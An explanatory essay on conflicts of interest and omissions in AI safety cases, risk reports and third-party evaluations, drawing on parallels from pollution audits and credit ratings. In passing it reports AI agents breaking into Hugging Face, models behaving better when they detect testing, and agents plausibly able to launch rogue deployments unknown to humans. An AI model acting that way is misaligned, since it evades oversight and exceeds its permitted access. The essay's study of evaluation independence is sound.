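# Conflicts of interest and omissions in AI safety cases and third-party audits

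## What safety cases and audits claim, and why readers must trust their authors

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers of their models and the precautions they take. Some of these documents report test results, and others argue that a model is safe enough to train, use or release. Outside organisations check part of this work, sometimes with access to models and records that the public never sees. Customers, insurers, governments and ordinary readers rely on the documents and the checks, but can repeat very little of the work behind them.

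Readers who cannot repeat the work face two problems. The author may stand to gain from a reassuring conclusion, which is a conflict of interest, or may leave out information that would have changed the conclusion, which is an omission. Other industries have both problems too, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judge that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing.)

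### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries where a failure can kill people adopted it later. Interest in applying it to AI has grown since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

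The claim is a statement about the system. The evidence is whatever supports it, such as test scores, expert opinion or development logs. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the easiest part to skip. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the claim must concern an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available techniques" describes a process, so someone must still explain why passing those tests makes the model safe enough in the setting where people will use it.

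Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an example. The authors come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because it lacks the ability to give attackers dangerous help. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer narrows it in steps:

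1. Pick a concrete way for harm to come about. Here, someone with technical training but no expertise in hacking uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and so performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.
2. Pick tasks that stand in for that harm. Here they are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
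3. Run the model on the tasks. The claim at the bottom is now specific enough to check: the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks.

The scores are the evidence. The argument uses two kinds of inference, each of which relies on an assumption. Decomposition splits a broad risk into parts and shows that each part is acceptable, which assumes that the list of parts is complete. Substitution treats performance on the exercises as a measure of performance against real targets, which assumes that the exercises and test conditions are realistic. Most of the uncertainty is in these assumptions. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or the step from its evidence to the claim. One defeater for the cyber case would be that the testers gave the model fewer attempts or worse tools than a real attacker would have, which a reader cannot tell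 from the score alone.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, criticise this template and the AI literature around it. For new kinds of attack, the template offers evidence that the developer will monitor for them, revise the case and respond, but no argument linking this evidence to the claim that the model poses no such risk. Their wider complaint is about timing. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many, whereas AI developers tend to build the model first and assemble the case when they want to release it. Safety engineers call a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". Goemans and colleagues concede that their template guarantees nothing, but defend it as a way to write down an argument that developers were already making implicitly, so that critics can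 find the step they dispute. That seems a fair defence of the format, but it does not remove the worry about timing. Timing also bears on omissions, because an author who writes the case at the end has a whole record of results to choose from.

In 2024 developers relied mostly on arguments from inability, like the one above. These get harder to make as models improve. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached one of the company's capability thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of harm, it has to argue that its safeguards would hold, or that the model would behave well even where it could do harm. Most of the evidence for either claim is inside the company.

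### System cards and risk reports

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It need not contain an argument that the model is safe, and details of how the developer got its results "can be scant", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

A risk report is a developer's assessment of the dangers its models pose and the measures against them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish one every three to six months, even if it hasn't released a model in that time. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public, plus any internal-only models that pose certain risks well beyond those of models in earlier reports. It must set out the ways the models could cause catastrophe, the evidence on each, the measures in place, the remaining risk, and whether Anthropic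 thinks the benefits justify that risk.

Safety cases and risk reports share much of their content, and a risk report can contain a safety case. But a safety case is meant to show that the system is safe enough, while a risk report should be able to come out either way. Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. Still, Anthropic's own experts write the report, and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the policy, welcomes the added transparency and notes that it still largely depends on self-reporting.

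What counts as a gap depends on the type of document. Leaving out an overall judgment of risk is a gap in a risk report but not in a system card, where test scores are enough.

### Who checks, and what each check can support

A handful of organisations did most of the outside work that drew public attention in 2026. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning covertly work against their developers' intentions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart with finding problems that developers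 then fixed. Commercial assessors include the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic brought in during September 2026. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to having embedded evaluators work inside their offices and systems.

People often call all of this auditing. It covers at least four different jobs, and a favourable result means something different in each.

The most familiar job is running tests on a model. When testers get a model to break into a computer system, they have shown that it can. Failing to get it to do so is much weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with more time or better tools might succeed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the settings of the test. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may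 behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before release, and so could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development. The article's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

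Other reviews assess the developer's methods, and the reviewer may never use the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two versions. In one, the reviewer asks whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures, such as whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles, or whether a quiz on pathogens has much to do with building a weapon. In the other, the reviewer checks the whole chain of reasoning from results to conclusion for faults, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. METR's *Featured Research* includes several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A good review supports the claim that the conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but it cannot show that the developer ran the tests correctly or that the safeguards work in practice as they do on paper. The Forum also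 says reviewers should catch selective use of supportive data, but this is hard when they see only the data the developer selected.

A compliance review checks only whether the developer did what its own safety framework requires. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Accountants, law firms and consultancies could do much of this work, since it resembles what they already do for banks. The paper separates compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep the risk down if the company followed it. A company can comply perfectly with a weak framework. Anthropic promises a third-party compliance review about once a year and states that it will cover procedure, "not substantive outcomes". A clean result would therefore show that Anthropic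 kept its procedural promises, but not whether its models are safe.

In a full third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims or practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. The audit can draw on the other three kinds of work and also cover things they need not, such as internal records, staff interviews and how the company decides to release a model. The more the auditor has to take on trust, the less a favourable result shows. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to describe this difference. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

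METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to such an audit across several companies. In this pilot exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that runs without human knowledge. The finding was based partly on how the companies use these models internally, which outsiders cannot observe. It also shows that an evaluator can publish something unwelcome to the developers it depends on for access.

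### Conflict of interest, omission and materiality

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias the judgment of someone whose judgment others rely on, whether or not it does. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if she writes a harsh report. A conflict matters most where the reader has to take the author's word. Apollo Research had a conflict when it argued for embedded evaluators, since it was taking steps to become one. But readers can see without trusting Apollo that its argument about timing holds, because a test of a finished model cannot show what an earlier version did.

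Developers decide whether a model is too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues call this a "structural conflict of interest" and describe how it can put pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of an assessment or sign it off early.

An omission is information that the author had or could have obtained but did not include in the report. Every report omits nearly everything, so the definition should cover only material information, meaning information likely to change a reasonable reader's conclusion or decision. Law and accounting have their own tests of materiality, and Anthropic's policy includes a similar one. Under that policy, a risk report is "significantly redacted" if the public version lacks information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader could not meaningfully judge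 whether to agree with the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies apply the test. As a partial safeguard, at least 200 employees see the full text and can object.

An omission may be justified, careless or strategic, and readers cannot tell which from the document alone. It is right to leave out details that would help someone build a biological weapon, even though they may be material, and trade secrets and personal privacy can also justify omissions. Other facts are missing because nobody recorded a test's settings or thought to ask a question, and some are left out because they would undermine the conclusion. A developer can mark each redaction and give a reason, as Anthropic undertakes to do, but readers have no sign of a result that was never included in the draft.

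Suppose the developer in the cyber example tests its model in five configurations. The model stays below the apprentice baseline in four of them and beats it in the fifth, where it had better tools. The developer publishes only the four. Every sentence in the document may be true, and the developer may even have an honest reason for dropping the fifth run, such as a scoring fault. A reader with the full data could find the fifth run and would hardly need to care who wrote the document. If the author had no stake in the result, a reader without the data could at least expect the omissions to include good and bad news alike. But here the reader lacks the data, and the author choosing what to publish has an incentive to reassure, so the omissions are more likely to be bad news. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders can rarely tell from published information whether a developer "softened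 or withheld" negative findings.

More openness would help only partly, because some of the evidence should stay confidential. This is the main reason to have an outsider examine it on the public's behalf. But the company under examination selects what the outsider sees, and the outsider then selects what to publish. METR says at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is useful, but it can cover only what the four companies showed METR.

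## How the authors and checkers of safety reports depend on AI developers

Developers produce most of the published evidence about their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and found that developers had run 68% of them internally. The rest came from a small group of outside organisations that work with multiple developers, and some receive funding from developers they evaluate. The paper could map only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so there are probably more ties.

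The international ethics code for accountants sorts such ties by how they can bias judgment. It lists five threats: self-interest, self-review, familiarity, intimidation and advocacy. One tie can pose several of these threats, and none requires dishonesty.

### Self-interest

A self-interest threat exists when someone's own stake, financial or otherwise, could sway her judgment. The clearest AI example is an employee who writes a safety case and owns shares in the company. Suppose her shares are worth $2 million and a six-month delay to a model would lower the company's value by 5%. Concluding that the model isn't ready would cost her $100,000. She could avoid that loss without lying, by accepting a doubtful assumption about how skilled attackers are, or by no longer looking for better ways to draw out a dangerous ability once the model has failed a few times. Salary creates a similar threat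 through promotion and job security, though it depends less directly on any one launch. Shares also give her some reason for caution, since a disaster could wipe them out. But a disaster is uncertain and would mostly harm other people, whereas a delay would soon reduce the value of her shares.

Evaluators can also hold shares in AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators will have come from these companies, and that people usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. An evaluator who still holds shares loses money if her report hurts her former employer, and may gain if it hurts a rival.

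A fee gives the evaluator's whole organisation a reason to keep the client happy, and the reason grows with the client's share of its income. According to Koivula and Tlaie, research on financial auditing has found that such incentives tilt findings towards management. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". (Fathom promotes a system of government-licensed evaluators.)

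Developers also give evaluators non-monetary support. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter model use. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a dispute over one report could disrupt its other work. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that its cheap use of the models and its work on unreleased ones "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

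Future access to models may matter more to evaluators than the tokens. An evaluator that can't see new models has little to report, and donors may lose interest in it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is secondhand and doesn't name the evaluators, but it fits METR's own disclosure.

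An evaluator that takes no money from an AI developer can still have a conflict of interest through its donors. If a donor's wealth consists largely of shares in an AI company, a harsh report on that company could reduce next year's gift, and the evaluator knows this without being told. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence because of its links to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it said in one report that it takes no payment from their employees either. These statements answer much of the criticism, but they do not cover donations from outside investors, who may have more at stake than most employees.

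### Self-review

A self-review threat exists when people judge work that they or their colleagues did earlier. For example, a team might build a filter to block requests for help with weapons, and then rate the filter for the safety case. The team members designed the filter against the attacks they could think of and will tend to test it against the same ones, so they will probably miss any weakness they overlooked while building it.

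Outsiders run a similar risk when they help to fix what they assess. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of four organisations that agreed in November 2026 to carry out embedded assessments at OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in his newsletter, thezvi, that this looks a lot like contract work. Such help may do more for safety than a public report would, but Goodfire would be judging its own work if it later assessed a model it had helped to repair.

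Internal audit is a partial remedy. Banks and other large companies employ auditors who took no part in the work under review and report to a committee of the board, so the managers they check can't easily overrule them. An AI developer could ask such a unit to re-examine each safety case before a release. Internal auditors could read everything, including test runs that the authors had discarded, with far fewer confidentiality problems than outsiders. Their salaries, and any shares they held, would still give them a conflict of interest, which the developer could reduce by paying them only in cash and letting only the board hire and dismiss them. Even then, the public would have only the company's account of what they found.

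### Familiarity

A checker who has known the people she checks for a long time, or is close to them, may become too sympathetic to them. She may accept a friend's explanation, for example, when she would ask a stranger for records. Accountants call this a familiarity threat. METR told readers of one report that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the evaluation project had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

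People also move between AI developers and the organizations that evaluate them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Moves from evaluator to developer raise a concern about self-interest as well as familiarity, because an evaluator may hope for a job at the company she is assessing. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to regulators who later join the firms they oversaw, a problem that some professions try to limit with waiting periods.

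The field is too small to avoid such ties. Freedman told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR therefore weighs "required skills" against "potential bias" under its new conflict of interest policy. That seems sensible, provided that readers learn which ties METR accepted.

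Apollo Research plans to embed a team of six in OpenAI for four months. The team may learn more there, since employees tend to be more candid with people they know. But the evaluators will also be criticising people they see every day.

### Intimidation

An intimidation threat exists when real or perceived pressure deters someone from judging objectively. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident.

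Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but the effect on other employees is the same either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If they are as afraid as he says, evaluators will hear less from the people who know most, even where a contract gives evaluators the right to interview them.

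Evaluators can feel pressure even if no one threatens them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor about to publish an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" This fear overlaps with self-interest, but differs mainly in that the evaluator expects a punishment rather than hoping for a reward.

### Advocacy, and Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

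An advocacy threat exists when someone promotes a client's position so much that she can no longer judge it objectively. Accenture faces this threat because one part of the firm evaluates Anthropic's Claude models and another part helps to sell them.

Accenture's sales role came first, through a joint business group that Anthropic (2025) announced on 9 December. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's largest deployment so far. The two companies also planned to develop products for banks, insurers, healthcare and the public sector, and to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture for designing new products. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation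 Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

The evaluation role followed nine months later. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and six days later Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models, attacking them to expose flaws, assessing their alignment and checking their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch training, follow release decisions and question staff.

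Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. That figure is planned investment, not Accenture's fee. The deal isn't exclusive. Accenture may evaluate other developers, and Anthropic intends to bring in other evaluators.

Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm helps companies and governments deploy AI, so it understands how businesses use AI in practice and will bring that perspective to the evaluations. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", at a time when there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In the long run, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Anthropic had already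 proposed this in a policy framework in June.

Urgency doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a firm with a stake in selling Claude, though it is a fair reason to pay now instead of waiting for a fund that nobody has set up. The experience that Anthropic values comes partly from the same kind of commercial work that creates the conflict. For example, the joint business group offers to help banks use Claude to automate compliance work. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for that purpose, its parent company would have to explain the finding to its customers. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release. When NPR asked for comment, Accenture pointed to the press releases and Anthropic didn't respond.

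Accenture's size makes it less dependent on any one AI developer. It has many sources of income, whereas a small nonprofit might not survive a break with a leading developer. Accenture's partnership with OpenAI also gives it less reason to favour Anthropic over a rival, but more reason to reassure customers about AI in general.

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, was large but still not independent of its client. Koivula and Tlaie recall that it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The comparison with Accenture is imperfect, because much of Accenture's income from Claude would come from businesses other than Anthropic. Accenture therefore has less need to please Anthropic's managers than Andersen had to please Enron's, but it does need Claude to have a good reputation.

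On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the number of signatories later passed 200. The Straits Times quotes three minimum conditions from the letter:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business with them".
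- The evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Jefferson Public Radio also reports that the signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signatories also suggest that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as company safety staff.

These conditions allow Anthropic to pay Accenture, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what Faculty finds. The joint business group is the obstacle, because a dedicated practice with 30,000 trained staff is surely "significant". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points to the same conflict. Anthropic's own announcements describe both roles, so readers don't have to rely on the signatories, who include evaluators, some of which may compete with consultancies for this work.

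Accenture could separate the roles more sharply by keeping Faculty's evaluators out of the Claude business and not tying their pay or promotion to Claude sales. That would protect individual evaluators from some of the pressure, although Accenture would still own both businesses.

### What dependence remains without a fee

Several evaluators operate without fees from developers. METR relies on donations. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so this is enough for it to turn down developers' money. Vals AI, a startup that tests how well models perform industry tasks, raised $40 million in August, so it answers to investors who presumably want a return.

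Apollo Research has commercial products alongside its research. Income from other customers can make an evaluator less dependent on the developers it assesses. But an evaluator that sells safety tools gains when customers worry about unsafe models, so its findings could be biased towards overstating risk.

According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it believed it could be more valuable without a sale. If so, its leaders gave up a lot of money to stay independent, which counts in their favour. But OpenAI could make another offer, and a company assessing a possible buyer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

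Transluce takes no payment for its review of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI instead provides computing power, devices and temporary workspace for a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026. These cover the costs of testing and don't enrich Transluce. OpenAI has more influence because it must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request during the pilot.

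Checking staff for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but a developer that can veto staff could also use that power to keep out its sharpest critics. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The promise doesn't cover access that its staff decide not to request. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating access for it while writing its first report.

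METR can test released AI models without the developer's help, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model that exists only inside the company, however much it receives in donations. Its website lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR carried out three of them with no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their models for anyone to download. It labels every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model a partnership, though it says it occasionally tests those companies' models after release without their help.

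For that reason, the pooled funding that Anthropic favours would solve only part of the problem. The developer would no longer pay its own evaluator, but it could still decide whom to let in and whether to invite them back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be. An evaluator with a legal right of access would risk less by publishing unfavourable findings. Evaluators sometimes publish such findings despite the risk, as METR did about rogue deployments, but those cases don't show how often evaluators soften what they report.

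### FrontierMath and a funder few people knew about

Readers can allow for a tie to an AI developer only if they know about it. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original and very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, released in November 2024. Many of the people who helped build it didn't know about its tie to a developer. The test measures mathematical ability and has no direct bearing on safety, but its funding posed the same problems as the funding of safety evaluations.

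On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from less than 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. That support became widely known only in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't heard of OpenAI's role. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

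Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

OpenAI's access to the questions mattered more than its funding. People who treat a test score as a measure of ability assume that the developer hasn't studied the questions, but here they had only OpenAI's unwritten promise that it hadn't trained on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. The gap doesn't show that access inflated OpenAI's score, because OpenAI had used an earlier version with more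 computing power and Epoch used an updated set of problems.

Epoch responded mainly by disclosing more and withholding more from OpenAI. It said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them. This lets Epoch check whether a model does suspiciously well on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors more clearly at the outset who was paying and who would see their work. When OpenAI funded a harder set of 50 problems later in 2025, Epoch disclosed the funding and withheld 20 of the problems from the company.

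## What happens when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on companies choosing and paying their own auditors comes from outside AI. Economists and psychologists who studied factories, bond issuers, accountants and drug companies mostly found that people who check a company's work favor whoever they are working for. This bias was slight in some settings and made the audits worthless in others, so how much it would affect AI audits depends on which of these settings AI resembles.

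### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most useful study is a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors, then compared the auditors' readings with independent ones (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Under the usual system, which a court introduced in 1996, a plant likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

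A plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, and the prices suggest that many did. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, auditors often skipped measurements and presumably made up the numbers. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a token review.

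The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
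3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year only, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. They had even put some far cleaner plants in that band, probably because writing down a safe number was cheaper than measuring. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

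The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued, though. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audit. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely moved. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator penalized plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in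 fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

Nobody can say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on each other. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. If the fee rises but nobody re-checks the readings, an auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own, because reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system and jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the bonus began. But every auditor in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so something else could have caused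 the jump.

For AI, the most worrying part is that the old system failed despite having certified auditors, rotation and a severe penalty for lying, much like some licensing schemes now proposed for AI. The remedy is harder to copy. A second team can measure the same smoke with the same equipment, or re-run a fixed set of tasks on the same version of a model, but no instrument directly measures whether a company's monitoring would catch a model that was trying to evade it. Gujarat also had dozens of interchangeable audit firms making one-day visits, whereas an AI evaluator may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of time or money.

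### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

A credit rating grades how likely a company is to repay its bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

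Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. Moody's was already charging issuers throughout this period. While investors were still paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same ones. S&P's ratings rose only for the bonds that created the greatest conflict of interest, which were those that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had most to gain from a better rating.

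Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. That bias is small compared with the one in Gujarat. One likely reason is that investors eventually find out which companies default, so an agency that inflates everyone's ratings stops being useful to them.

S&P's ratings may have risen because it had better information. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer should help an agency get information that the public doesn't have. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. This doesn't rule out bias, since an agency can learn more about all its clients and still rate the most profitable ones too highly.

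Later comparisons are just as mixed. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with one paid by investors, Egan-Jones. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors' interests can also bias ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which people's ratings favoured the interests of the investors paying them, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating.

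Bonsall's argument applies directly to AI, where an evaluator without access can say little about an unreleased model. A developer may give more access to an evaluator it pays than to one forced on it. But a bias like the one at S&P would be much harder to detect in AI. The researchers could detect it only because Moody's rated the same bonds, and evaluators paid by different parties seldom judge the same claim about the same model. AI evaluations also lack the regular check that defaults provide for bond ratings. If an evaluator wrongly accepts that a model won't cause a catastrophe, years may pass before anyone finds out, and it is hard to tell whether a catastrophe was avoided through luck or because the evaluator was right.

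### Bias that people underestimate in themselves

Bonuses and penalties work best on auditors who knowingly distort their findings. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people who want to judge impartially can do so while serving a client.

The first study involved 139 auditors at one of America's four biggest accounting firms. They read five cases that the accounting rules don't clearly settle. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. No real client was involved and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from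 Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an agent for each of them. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth. They could earn extra money if their estimates were close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

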